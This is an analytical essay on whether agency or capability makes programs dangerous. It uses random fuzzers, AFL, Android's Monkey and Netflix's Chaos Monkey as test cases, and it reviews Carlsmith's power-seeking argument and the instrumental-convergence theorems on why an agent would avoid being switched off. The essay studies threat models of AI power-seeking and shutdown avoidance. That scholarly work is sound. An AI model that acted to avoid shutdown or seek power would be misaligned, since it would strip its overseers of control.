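# Whether agency or capability makes a program dangerous, tested on fuzzers, random generators and AI agents

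## The claim and the terms it needs

Fuzzing means testing software by feeding it input that nobody would send on purpose. The testing program, a fuzzer, generates random bytes or mutates a valid file, passes the result to a target program, and records which inputs make the target crash or hang. It repeats this, often millions of times. A tester may run a fuzzer with administrator's rights on a whole rack of machines, and it can break much of what it touches.

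Still, nobody seems to fear that a fuzzer will bring down civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sorts the routes from AI to catastrophe into misaligned autonomous systems, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and a generator of random input doesn't fit naturally into any of them. The lack of fear is a little odd if danger comes from destructive power or wide access, because a fuzzer can have plenty of both. A common explanation is that a fuzzer has no goals. On this view, agency, the pursuit of goals, makes a program dangerous on the largest scale, and power and access matter much less.

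Here, "the largest scale" means the scale of a catastrophe, which is harm to a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A week without banking or electricity would be dreadful but would not qualify, because people could repair the damage.

### Six terms

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions because of their expected effect on some outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. A taxi driver who hears that the bridge is closed and takes the tunnel is an agent. *Agency* is the degree to which a system behaves like this, and it varies widely. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) puts a thermostat at one end of the range and, at the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

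A *tool* produces output on request and leaves its user to choose what to do. A satnav, for example, displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. If an engineer connects the same route-finding software to the steering wheel, it becomes part of an agent.

People often confuse capability with access. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone or something directs it at a task; *access* is the set of files, networks, machines, money or people that its output can affect. A locksmith has the capability to open most doors in a building, while the cleaner with the master key may lack that skill but has the access. Fuzzers tend to be more like the cleaner. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction for AI models, and point out that two copies of one model can carry quite different risks if one is in an isolated test environment and the other can use tools and talk to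 the public.

*Optimisation* is any process that makes outcomes that rank high on some measure more likely than they would be by chance. It doesn't require a mind or a plan. A gravel sieve, for example, optimises for large stones. It does this by *selection*, the simplest kind of optimisation, which keeps the candidates that pass a test and discards the rest.

*Intrinsic risk* is the danger that a thing carries into most settings, as opposed to danger that depends on what it is connected to. A rabid dog has high intrinsic risk because it is dangerous in nearly any room. A light switch wired to a bomb is also dangerous, but only because of the bomb.

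### The argument in four premises

With these terms the common explanation becomes an argument:

1. A catastrophe needs harm that persists against people who are trying to stop it.
2. Only a system that adapts to obstacles produces such harm reliably.
3. Adapting to obstacles is what goal-directed systems do.
4. Random programs and fixed programs do not adapt to obstacles.

So, the argument concludes, the thing to fear in a program is agency.

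*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, contains something close to the first two premises. Carlsmith says the damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown can be terrible but is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid the clean-up, whereas a capable agent with bad objectives would work against the people trying to contain it. He allows that systems that don't seek power may still do a lot of harm, but argues that the power they already have limits that harm and that they won't fight to keep that power. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

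That argument is a good reason to worry more about agents, but less clearly a reason to worry only about them. Each of its premises also has a weakness.

Premise 1 assumes that people get a chance to resist. Sienicki and Sienicki note that some harmful processes may take effect before anyone can respond. They also describe a slow route, in which institutions hand over one decision after another until nobody can realistically take the authority back. Perhaps nobody resists the slow route because no single step looks worth fighting.

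Premise 2 depends mostly on the word "reliably", because a program that never adapts might still do lasting harm through luck, through sheer numbers, or because a person does the adapting.

Premise 3 has a logical gap. To attribute the danger to agency, the argument must establish that everything that adapts to obstacles has a goal. This doesn't follow from the claim that all goal-directed systems adapt, and even that claim is doubtful for weak kinds of goal-directedness. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of if-then reflexes ("if body is in hallway, move North"), arranged so that the house ends up tidy. The robot steadily tends towards a tidy house, but no process inside it searches for ways to get there, so she sees no reason to expect it to find a new route when someone blocks the usual one.

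Grace's robot supports premise 4 for fixed programs. The part of the premise about randomness looks safest, as long as no one keeps the random outputs that work.

Eight kinds of program put pressure on these premises at different points.

| Case | Premise under test | Where the pressure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A program that emits random bytes | 4 | Wide access may make up for the lack of adaptation |
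| A fuzzer that learns from feedback | 3 and 4 | It changes its inputs after each result; whether that is agency depends on the formal test |
| A faulty program wired to a dangerous system | 1 | The harm may be complete before anyone can oppose it |
| A program that copies itself | 2 | The harm may persist although no single copy adapts |
| Random plans selected because they work | 4 | A plan with a random origin may still get round obstacles |
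| A capable system built without goals | 2 and 3 | Capability may bring danger, or adaptation, without a goal |
| A molecule generator in human hands | 2 | The user does the adapting |
| An AI agent given a fuzzer's job | 3 | Real goal-directed systems may or may not work round what blocks them |

A rival explanation is that the danger comes from strong optimisation, whether or not an agent does the optimising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) comes close to this view in calling for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI, but its argument for loss of control depends on the systems being agentic.

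### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith does not himself hold that agency matters and capability doesn't. The systems that worry him meet three conditions at once.

The first is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It should be able to automate those tasks more or less fully.

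The second is agentic planning, which means using a world model to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how its actions would affect the world outside it. For Carlsmith, a system qualifies if it fits this description closely enough for the description to predict its behaviour. It doesn't need a particular algorithm or an explicit list of goals. Thermostats, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random don't qualify. Neither does a text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request, so long as it isn't choosing its output to promote an objective of its own.

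The third condition is strategic awareness, which requires a world model broad enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. One test is whether the system could predict, as accurately as a person could, what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans ahead by Carlsmith's standard, but it fails this condition because its model covers only the game.

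Carlsmith abbreviates the combination to "APS" and requires all of it, but he doesn't treat it as sufficient. The first of the six steps in his argument is that such systems will be possible to build. The later steps concern the incentives to build them, the difficulty of giving them safe objectives, and whether their pursuit of power would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone. In 2021 he put the chance of all six steps happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

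"Agency rather than capability" is therefore a stronger claim than Carlsmith's. An agent with weak capabilities would pursue its goals and fail, and on his account it would be no cause for concern.

The fuzzer lacks both agentic planning and strategic awareness. It also seems to lack advanced capability, because although it may find crashes faster than any person could, finding crashes is a long way from automating the whole of hacking. Since three conditions are missing, we can't tell from the fuzzer's harmlessness which absence is responsible. To test whether agency is what matters, we need cases where capability or access is high and agency is low, or the other way round.

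### Why an agent would avoid its off switch

The case for singling out agency rests mostly on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals have a reason to seek resources, continued operation and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the idea to papers by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. The paper repeats the stock example of a robot that cares only about fetching coffee but still has a reason to survive, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

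A small calculation makes the point more exact. Suppose that a system faces a choice between two actions. One switches it off for good. The other leads on to *k* further end states, and the system can go to whichever of them it likes. Counting "off", there are *k* + 1 end states. Give each one a value, and draw all the values independently from a single continuous distribution (continuous so that ties don't occur). A system that heads for the end state with the highest value will choose "off" only if "off" happens to come out on top. The draw favours no state over any other, so this happens with probability 1/(*k* + 1), and therefore

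P(the best choice avoids "off") = *k*/(*k* + 1).

For *k* = 3 the probability is 3/4, and for *k* = 99 it is 99%. The set-up included no preference for staying on. The probability is high because "off" is only one of many possible states, and the best state is usually one of the others.

A program that chooses its first action by tossing a coin avoids "off" half the time, whether there are three other end states or three million.

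Random choice is not necessarily safe, however. A program that picks one of the *k* + 1 end states with equal probability and then goes there avoids "off" with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), exactly as often as the system that picks the best. So a high rate of avoiding "off" is not by itself a sign that a program is pursuing value. Unlike the coin-tosser, which chooses at random at each step, this program chooses only its destination at random.

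The gap widens when people repeatedly try to stop the program. Suppose there are ten forks in a row, each with one branch to the same "off" state, and the other *k* end states lie beyond the last fork. The coin-tosser gets past all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The system that picks the best end state still avoids "off" with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), because having ten branches that lead to "off" doesn't make "off" more valuable. The program with the randomly drawn destination does just as well if it can steer. But a program that takes the branch towards its destination at every fork is an agent by the definition above, even if its goal was drawn at random. A fuzzer that emits random bytes has no destination, and this is the best reason to think that premise 4 holds for it.

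The formal result behind the off-switch example comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Its models are Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as the model allows.

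Turner and colleagues don't need independent draws, because they take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If there are at least two states where a system could stay forever, then for any one of them, the policy with the best long-run average reward ends up somewhere else in at least half of the shufflings. With three or more such states, it is not true for every assignment of rewards that the policy ends up in the given state in at least half of the shufflings. In these models, being switched off is usually a state of this kind and has no exit, so a system that would do best elsewhere has to avoid being switched off. In their Pac-Man example, most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the real score, make it best not to run straight into a ghost.

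Here, the *power* of a state means roughly the best result attainable from it, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has power 1/2, the mean of a single draw. If the system can choose between two states to stay in, its current state has power 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws.

Whether "optimal policies seek power" holds depends on the structure of the environment, so it is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct a case with overlapping destinations in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of the reward functions drawn.

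The obvious objection to applying the theorem to actual software is that it concerns optimal policies averaged over shuffled rewards, while real systems are produced by training, which rarely yields optimal policies and doesn't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues concede most of this, writing that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

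A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of optimality. It requires only that a decision rule be "retargetable", meaning that changing some parameter can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Even a rule that chooses at random can be retargetable, which fits the hat example, but a "stubborn" rule that returns the same option for every parameter setting is not. The results are still about most parameter settings, and developers don't choose settings blindly.

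Thorstad (2026) takes this point further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent whose values rank shutdown first will shut itself down, even though most reorderings of those values would have led it to do something else, because it acts on the values it has.

He also objects to counting states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the system only counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the theorem's own logic, if Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. In the small example, if "off" becomes *m* separate states, the probability of avoiding them all falls to *k*/(*k* + *m*), which is 3% for *k* = 3 and *m* = 97. An intelligent agent would presumably notice that the 97 states are much the same and give their number no weight. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what such an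 agent would do in the original result as well. This seems right as a criticism of reading *k*/(*k* + 1) as a forecast, but it doesn't address the simpler argument that an agent which wants something outside the off state has a reason not to enter it.

Thorstad objects more generally that people conflate three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would be useful for many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He thinks the theorems support at most the weaker claims.

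Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis but supports it only in part. He models ignorance about an agent's goals as a random draw that favours no outcome over another, and finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. But without knowing something about an agent's actual goals, one often can't rank its options by power, and then the thesis predicts nothing. The thesis is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

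The contrast with a fuzzer needs only the weakest of Thorstad's three claims. An agent has some reason to get around a person trying to stop it, whereas a blind generator has no reason to do anything. How hard the agent tries depends on what else it values. Whether it succeeds depends on its capability and access. The off-switch example assumed sufficient capability and access by letting the system reach whichever end state it preferred.

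## A program that emits random bytes

The simplest fuzzer emits random bytes and ignores what happens next, so premise 4, that random programs don't adapt to obstacles, is true of it. But such a program would still be dangerous if it could do enormous harm just by writing to enough machines.

### Thirty years of random input

Fuzzing began with a thunderstorm one night in the autumn of 1988. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was working from home over a telephone line connected to a UNIX computer in his office. The storm put noise on the line, and his modem had no error correction, so stray characters appeared among the ones he typed, as the textbook chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) explains. That was normal at the time, but he was surprised that the stray characters crashed text editors, word processors and network utilities.

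Miller offered the problem to his graduate class as a project, and one of the three teams that tried it succeeded. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) reported the result, the first fuzzing study, in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. Their program generated streams of up to 100,000 random characters per test, and a script fed them to one utility after another. Some streams contained only printable characters, while others included control characters and the zero byte. A second program imitated a terminal to test interactive software such as screen editors. They tested 88 utilities on six versions of UNIX, though not every utility on every version, and one command shell on a seventh.

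A utility failed if it crashed or hung, for example by looping forever. Anything else was a pass, even if the output was nonsense. The failure rate varied by version of UNIX, from 24.5% (12 of 49 utilities) on IBM's AIX to 33.3% (25 of 75) on Hewlett-Packard machines. In at least one case, the whole operating system crashed too.

The causes were mostly ordinary programming mistakes. Many programs copied their input into a fixed block of memory without checking that it would fit, or used an invalid pointer. Some ignored the error codes that functions returned. The equation formatter eqn treated certain characters as negative numbers and used them as table indexes. Other utilities failed because they passed the raw input to a second program, which crashed. The units program detected arithmetic errors, but its error handler only counted them and returned to the faulty code, so the program looped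 forever.

In 2006 Miller, Cooksey and Moore, in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, tried the same approach on Apple's Mac OS X. Only 10 of 135 command-line utilities (7%) crashed. To test graphical applications, they wrote a program that pressed keys, clicked and dragged at random, using only actions that a real user could have performed. Of 30 applications, 20 crashed and two hung.

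The Wisconsin group's latest repetition of its tests is *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020). Failures came to 9 of 74 utilities on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), another chapter of the same textbook, notes that the failure rates had risen from 9% on Linux in 1995 and 7% on macOS in 2006. But the lists of utilities had changed, and the largest test files had grown from 100 kilobytes to about 100 megabytes. Nine utilities failed only on inputs above the old limit, so part of the rise probably comes from harder tests. Still, the crude method clearly works. In *Throwing Random Arguments at System Binaries* (April 2026), a Fedora Linux user reported an informal test in which random arguments crashed several utilities, including eqn.

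### Crashing a program and steering it

Random bytes crash software so often because a fragile program can fail in a huge number of ways. Some of the failures in the 2020 study needed only one particular character. The search utility `look` hung if the first byte of a file was zero, and the parser generator `bison` hung on a file containing only a carriage return. FreeBSD's `make` could run past the end of its memory if a line had more opening brackets than closing ones, which must be true of many random lines.

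Making a program do something in particular is much harder than crashing it. Suppose an input is too long for its block of memory and overwrites the address of the next instruction the program should run. On a 32-bit machine that address is four bytes long, so it has about 4.3 billion possible values. Nearly all of them crash the program. To take control, an intruder needs one of the few that lead to useful instructions, and usually has to supply those instructions as well. Robert Morris's worm, which spread across the internet in 1988, got into machines through a program that didn't check the length of its input. The same failure to check caused some of the crashes in the first Wisconsin study.

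In that study, random input also exposed a fault that people then made worse. The random tests produced the five characters `!o%8f`, which crashed one version of csh, a command shell. In csh, an exclamation mark repeats an earlier command. When there was no such command, csh passed the text to a printing function, which treated `%8f` as an instruction to print a number eight characters wide. No number had been supplied, and csh crashed. Miller and colleagues worked this out and then typed `!o%888888888f`. Most versions of csh tried to pad a number to 888,888,888 characters and printed blanks more or less forever. Writing this second string required an understanding of the fault that the generator had found.

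Suppose that a generator emits *n* bytes per try, and that each byte is independently and equally likely to take any of its 256 values. The probability of producing a specific *n*-byte string is then 1/256ⁿ per try, so finding it takes 256ⁿ tries on average. The table gives the average wait if each machine makes a billion tries a second.

| Length of the string | Average number of tries | One machine | A million machines |
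|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds | 4 microseconds |
| 8 bytes | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years | 5 hours |
| 16 bytes | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years | 10¹⁶ years |

If *K* different strings would do the same harm, the average falls to 256ⁿ/*K*. So a long message isn't necessarily hard to find. If a message has 16 bytes but 12 of them can be anything, *K* is 256¹² and the wait is back to 4 seconds. What matters is the number of bytes that have to be right, which is

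*n* − log₂₅₆ *K*.

At a billion tries a second, a generator makes about 3 × 10¹⁶ tries in a year, enough for just under seven such bytes. A million machines running for the same year are enough for a little over nine. Multiplying the machines by a million adds only about two and a half bytes, which is a fairly strong answer to the worry that wide access could make up for a lack of adaptation.

*K* is usually hard to know, though, and it can change the answer a lot. There are about 7.7 billion strings of five printable characters, yet `!o%8f` turned up in streams of at most 100,000 characters, so presumably many other strings would have set off the same fault. At a billion random tries a second, finding the exact 13-character handwritten string would take about 1.6 billion years. But if any nine-digit width would do, *K* is 900 million and the time falls to under two years.

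In practice, therefore, random bytes can cause only harms that are short to specify or that very many different byte strings would produce. Crashes often meet both conditions, but a plan for disempowering humanity presumably meets neither. Even if a single 60-character instruction could be worded in 10³⁰ different ways, the program would still have to get the equivalent of more than 47 bytes right by chance.

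The calculation assumes that every try starts from scratch. That isn't true of fuzzers that learn from their results, or of anyone who goes through random output and keeps what works. Progress can also persist without any learning or selection. Suppose a harm has three stages, each of which needs four correct bytes. A blind generator gets through all three in about 13 seconds if completed stages stay completed, but takes about 2.5 trillion years if any mistake sends it back to the beginning, because it then needs 12 correct bytes in a row.

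This matters for premise 1, which is about harm that persists while people try to stop it. If people repair the damage after each failed attempt, the generator has to start over. Even simple repairs work, because the generator doesn't adapt to them. If nobody is watching, random steps can add up much faster than the figure for the whole string suggests.

### The same stream into three different receivers

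In an ordinary fuzz test, the bytes go to a program that someone is testing. When the program crashes, the script saves the input for study and the next test begins. The damage is one stopped program, which the tester can restart.

Random bytes are riskier when sent to a command shell, because the shell treats each line as an instruction. On UNIX, `rm *` deletes the ordinary files in the current folder. The command is five bytes long, including the Enter key, so a random generator making a billion tries a second would produce it in about 18 minutes on average. No real shell is that fast. At a thousand tries a second, it would take about 35 years, but many other short commands also do damage, and one of them would probably come up sooner. *Classic Fuzz Testing* asks students to write a simple fuzzer and warns them to keep it away from commands such as `rm`.

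The Wisconsin testers had this kind of trouble. They report in the 2020 study that nobody can usefully fuzz the shutdown command, because it does nothing for a normal user and takes down the whole system for an administrator. The utilities top and htop, which display running programs and let the user stop any of them with a few keystrokes, caused subtler problems. During random testing they sometimes killed the tester's login session or the fuzzing tools themselves.

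The random stream had, in effect, switched itself off. Most agents would have had a reason to avoid this, but the stream was as likely to produce the few keystrokes that ended its run as any other few keystrokes.

Now suppose the bytes go to the controller of a physical device, such as a pump or a valve. The controller accepts two-byte messages, where the first byte selects a setting and the second gives its new value. There are only 65,536 possible messages, so at a thousand messages a second, a random stream would hit any particular one about once a minute, including one that opens the valve at the wrong moment. If the designer adds a four-byte checksum, which the controller recalculates to detect garbled messages, only about one random message in 4.3 billion would get through, or one every 50 days at the same rate. With a 16-byte authentication code, which a sender can compute only with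 a secret key, random messages would essentially never get through.

The generator has no agency in any of these examples, and its capability is the same in all of them. Only its access changes, in particular how many bytes the receiver needs before it does something dangerous. Premise 4 still holds, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because someone could build a machine in which two wrong bytes are enough to cause a disaster. It would be odd to blame the generator for that, since a loose cable could cause the same disaster, and so could an ordinary software fault, which is how accidents in critical systems tend to happen.

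### Random programs with real privileges

Some companies do give random programs real powers. Android, Google's operating system for phones, comes with a testing tool called the Monkey. According to Android Developers, the official documentation, it sends pseudo-random clicks, touches, gestures and some system-level events to a phone or an emulator. A developer can restrict it to a single app.

Clicking at random is more powerful than emitting random bytes, because the designers of an interface have already specified most of what each action does. A "Delete all" button reduces a long series of exact instructions to one tap, so the Monkey, like a human user, has to get only a few things right to trigger it.

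Android's developers seem to have learned this when a phone in their "monkey lab" called 911. The story is second-hand. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, lawgimenez, quotes it from a book. The lab grew from seven devices to more than 400, and one day the engineer in charge walked in and heard an emergency operator asking what his emergency was.

A program that presses random keys on a phone could plausibly call 911 by accident, because the number is so short. On a keypad with twelve keys and a call button, four random presses starting from an empty screen dial 911 once in 28,561 attempts. If 400 phones each made one such attempt a second, the lab would call the emergency services about every 71 seconds. The true rate would be far lower, since real testers spend most of their time on other screens.

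The developers responded by adding a function, `isUserAMonkey()`, that lets software check whether the current user is a random tester and, if so, refuse to dial the phone or reset the device. A note in the e Foundation's copy of Android's source code also mentions preventing posts to public forums. The simple check works because the Monkey doesn't look for another way to dial the phone, though it may still find one by chance if the developers left any unblocked.

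Netflix gave a random program, Chaos Monkey, the power to switch off its servers. Netflix (2011) compares this to puncturing your own tyre once a week in the driveway to find out whether you can change it. Ariel Tseitlin, then the company's director of cloud solutions, described the mechanism in ACM Queue in 2013. Every hour, Chaos Monkey looks up which services are running, makes a random draw for each, and shuts down the chosen servers through Amazon's ordinary control interface. The teams that run the services can change the odds or opt out.

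By 2012 Chaos Monkey had shut down more than 65,000 servers in Netflix's live and test systems. SiliconANGLE's *As Promised, NetFlix Open Sources Chaos Monkey* (2012) quotes the company as saying, "Most of the time nobody notices". Netflix had built its services so that other servers take over when one disappears.

Chaos Monkey doesn't need to produce a shutdown command by chance, because its programmers wrote the command and gave it the credentials to carry it out. Only the choice of target is random. The command works as intended on whichever server is selected, so the possible harm depends on what people put on the list. If they had listed the safety systems of nuclear power stations, a random draw would be about as alarming as a deliberate choice. Tseitlin calls the monkeys "autonomous agents", but Chaos Monkey isn't an agent in the sense used here. It doesn't choose servers for the effects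 of stopping them, and it would carry on in the same way if stopping them had no effect.

Netflix still had reason to be careful. The IEEE Computer Society reports that Chaos Monkey ran during business hours, when engineers were available to fix whatever broke. Once, it shut down a server that someone had configured by hand to keep network addresses synchronized. Amazon's system automatically replaced the server without the special settings, which caused an incident. The random shutdown was only part of the cause, along with the undocumented fix and the automatic repair that didn't include it.

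A related tool, Latency Monkey, was more dangerous even though it only slowed servers' replies. In *What I have learned doing chaos at Netfix*, slides about his time at the company, Hochstein (2018) says that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he arrived and that Latency Monkey was "too dangerous". Tseitlin's article suggests why. Healthy servers can replace a dead one, but a server that still works, only badly, is harder to detect, and other services may keep waiting for it. The danger of a random act therefore depends a lot on whether the surrounding system notices the damage and can recover, not just on how destructive the act looks.

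Tseitlin also says that engineers must stop the monkeys during a real failure, because more random shutdowns would weaken a system already in trouble. Chaos Monkey could make the failure worse if nobody remembered to stop it. But it does nothing to keep itself running, so the engineers have only the failure to deal with.

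## A fuzzer that learns from feedback

Unlike a blind fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, saves some of its failed tries and builds on them. It still picks many of its changes at random, but it can get past obstacles that would hold up a blind generator for longer than the age of the universe. This is a problem for premise 4, that random programs don't adapt to obstacles. It is also a problem for premise 3, which attributes adapting to goal-directed systems, because it is hard to say whether AFL has a goal.

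### How AFL works

A tester first instruments the target program by compiling it with a special compiler, which adds a few instructions at each branching point in the code. When the target runs, these instructions record which jumps it made from one block of code to another, and roughly how often. AFL sorts the counts into eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on, up to 128 or more), so a loop that runs five times leaves the same record as one that runs four times, but a loop that runs eight times leaves a different one.

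The tester also supplies at least one small file, called a seed. AFL puts the seeds in a queue and repeats the following cycle:

1. Take the next file from the queue, and trim it if a shorter version makes the target run the same code.
2. Change it. Some changes are systematic, such as flipping each bit in turn or inserting numbers that often cause trouble, like zero. Others are random, and AFL may make more than a hundred of them at once. If progress stops, it also splices two files together.
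3. Run the target on each changed file.
4. If the target crashes or hangs, save the file for the tester.
5. If the run left a record that no earlier run had left, add the file to the queue. Otherwise, discard it.

The last step is *coverage guidance*, where "coverage" means how much of the target's code the inputs have reached. The fuzzer keeps any file that makes the target run code no earlier file reached, whether or not the file looks sensible.

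AFL selects inputs much as the gravel sieve selects stones. Unlike the sieve, it also makes altered copies of what it keeps, so each round of selection changes what it tries in the next.

### A JPEG from the word "hello"

Zalewski showed how far this can go in a 2014 blog post, *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*. He fuzzed djpeg, a small program that decodes JPEG images, starting from a text file containing only the word "hello".

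Djpeg rejected the seed at once. A JPEG file starts with two bytes, written ff and d8 in hexadecimal, and the seed started with the letters h and e. Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried a version with ff as its first byte. Djpeg still reported that this was not a JPEG file, but it ran slightly different code first, so AFL kept the file. One altered copy of that file had d8 as its second byte, which completed a valid header, and djpeg now reported that the JPEG file had ended too early.

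Over several hundred generations and several hundred million runs of djpeg, the queue filled with files that had more and more of a JPEG's internal structure, such as the tables a decoder needs to unpack the image. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, one file decoded as a blank grey picture, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. More interesting pictures soon followed, because AFL now had a valid image to alter.

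Several hundred million blind tries are enough to find only about three and a half exact bytes. Zalewski says that making a JPEG in one go would have required dozens of random tweaks to all be right. If two dozen bytes have to be right, a blind generator needs about 6 × 10⁵⁷ tries, so it would practically never make a JPEG. AFL made one in an afternoon, which makes it a remarkably strong optimiser by the definition of optimisation used here.

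AFL produced the images without any information about image formats, and Zalewski didn't adjust any settings. He reports that AFL also makes GIFs when the target is a GIF library, and writes valid scripts when the target is the bash shell. AFL selected only for inputs that ran new code, and images appeared because much of djpeg's code doesn't run unless the input is nearly a proper JPEG.

### Four bytes, one at a time

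To see where the speed comes from, suppose a target does nothing interesting unless its input starts with a particular four-byte marker. As before, a blind generator needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to produce that marker.

Now suppose the target checks the marker one byte at a time and runs a new piece of code after each match. A fuzzer that guesses the first byte at random needs 256 tries on average. It then keeps the file that worked and guesses the next byte the same way, so a four-byte marker takes an average of 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. For a marker of *n* bytes, the average falls from 256ⁿ to 256 × *n*. A 16-byte marker takes 4,096 tries instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸.

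That assumes the fuzzer changes the right byte each time. If it changes a random byte in a 1,000-byte file, each step takes 1,000 times as many tries, and the total is about a million. That is still about 4,000 times fewer than 4.3 billion.

AFL gets no feedback on partial matches when the target compares four bytes in a single operation. A file with three correct bytes then makes the target run exactly the same code as a file with none, so AFL doesn't keep the better file and again needs about 4.3 billion tries. Zalewski gives the example of a program that compares a whole password at once. For the same reason, he expected AFL to have difficulty producing PNG images or complex web pages from a seed like "hello".

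AFL's home page now points users to AFL++, a more complex successor by other developers, whose manual describes two ways round this problem. The AFL++ compiler can split a comparison into smaller ones, which restores the partial signal. Or the instrumented target can pass the fuzzer the value it compares the input with, and the fuzzer then tries that value at different places in the file. According to the manual, the second method is usually better, provided the target doesn't transform its input before comparing it.

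| How the target checks a four-byte marker | Approximate number of tries |
|---|---|
| All four bytes at once | 4.3 billion on average |
| One byte at a time, at a known position | 1,024 on average |
| One byte at a time, with the fuzzer changing a random byte of a 1,000-byte file | 1 million on average |
| All at once, but the target passes the expected value to the fuzzer | Under 1,000 at most, one for each possible position in a 1,000-byte file |

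All of this depends on people preparing the target. For a checksum that covers the whole file, for example, the AFL++ manual advises testers to change the target's source code so that the test version skips the check. The fuzzer does not make this change itself. Against an unmodified pump controller with a 16-byte authentication code, AFL would do no better than random bytes.

### What the manual warns about

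AFL's documentation lists the risks that fuzzing poses to the computer running it. The processor will run hot. Most processors slow down if the cooling fails, but the documentation doesn't entirely rule out something blowing up, especially on a laptop or phone. The target program may take gigabytes of memory or fill the disk with junk, so the documentation advises against fuzzing on a system where losing data would be unacceptable. A fuzzing run also involves billions of reads and writes, which can shorten a disk's life.

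The AFL++ manual repeats these warnings and adds one about AFL++'s set-up scripts, which speed up fuzzing but weaken the computer's protection against attack. The manual therefore recommends a strong firewall.

Feedback could make some of these accidents worse. In bash, for instance, `>` followed by a name creates an empty file with that name, or empties the file if it already exists. If a script that does this reaches code in bash that earlier inputs hadn't reached, AFL will keep the script and make many altered copies, presumably with different file names. A careless tester could lose a lot of files this way, even though AFL doesn't select for losing files.

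The list of limitations in AFL's documentation includes the joke "Occasionally, sentient machines rise against their creators" and refers anyone affected to a page on Zalewski's website. The joke works because AFL is obviously not that kind of machine. By default, the AFL++ version runs until someone stops it, for example by pressing Control-C, and nothing in the fuzzing cycle would make it resist.

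### Is AFL an agent?

AFL is easy to describe as if it were an agent. In Zalewski's account of the JPEG experiment, the fuzzer "notices" a different code path, "decides" to reuse a file and has "realized" what the header means. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Researchers have tried to turn this idea into formal tests of agency, and three of these tests give rather different results for AFL.

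Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. An agent explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. They give the two kinds equal odds at the start and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = *G*/(*G* + *D*)

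Here *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the combined agent explanations, and *D* is its probability under the combined device explanations.

The test used a triangle that moved around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation fit its movements much better. The agent explanation fit better when the triangle headed straight for a balloon, and even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classed as a device, because a simple reflex predicted its movements better than a goal of avoiding walls did.

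For 100 random moves, the result was 92% device and 8% agent. That seems right for a random generator, but it is weak evidence for the device explanation, because both explanations predicted the moves slightly worse than guessing. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability gives a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, where lower is better. The device explanation scored 141.6 and the agent explanation 144.1.

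Applying the test to AFL takes some guesswork. The device explanation is short, since it is just the cycle described above. The agent explanation, "it is trying to reach new code", is even shorter, but it doesn't help predict which bytes AFL will change at random. Both explanations correctly predict which files AFL will keep. So AFL would probably be a borderline case, like the thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues put in that category because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. The answer also depends on the observer, as they intend. Someone who has read AFL's code has little need to mention a goal, but someone who saw only the files changing from "hello" into a picture might find a goal very useful for explaining the change.
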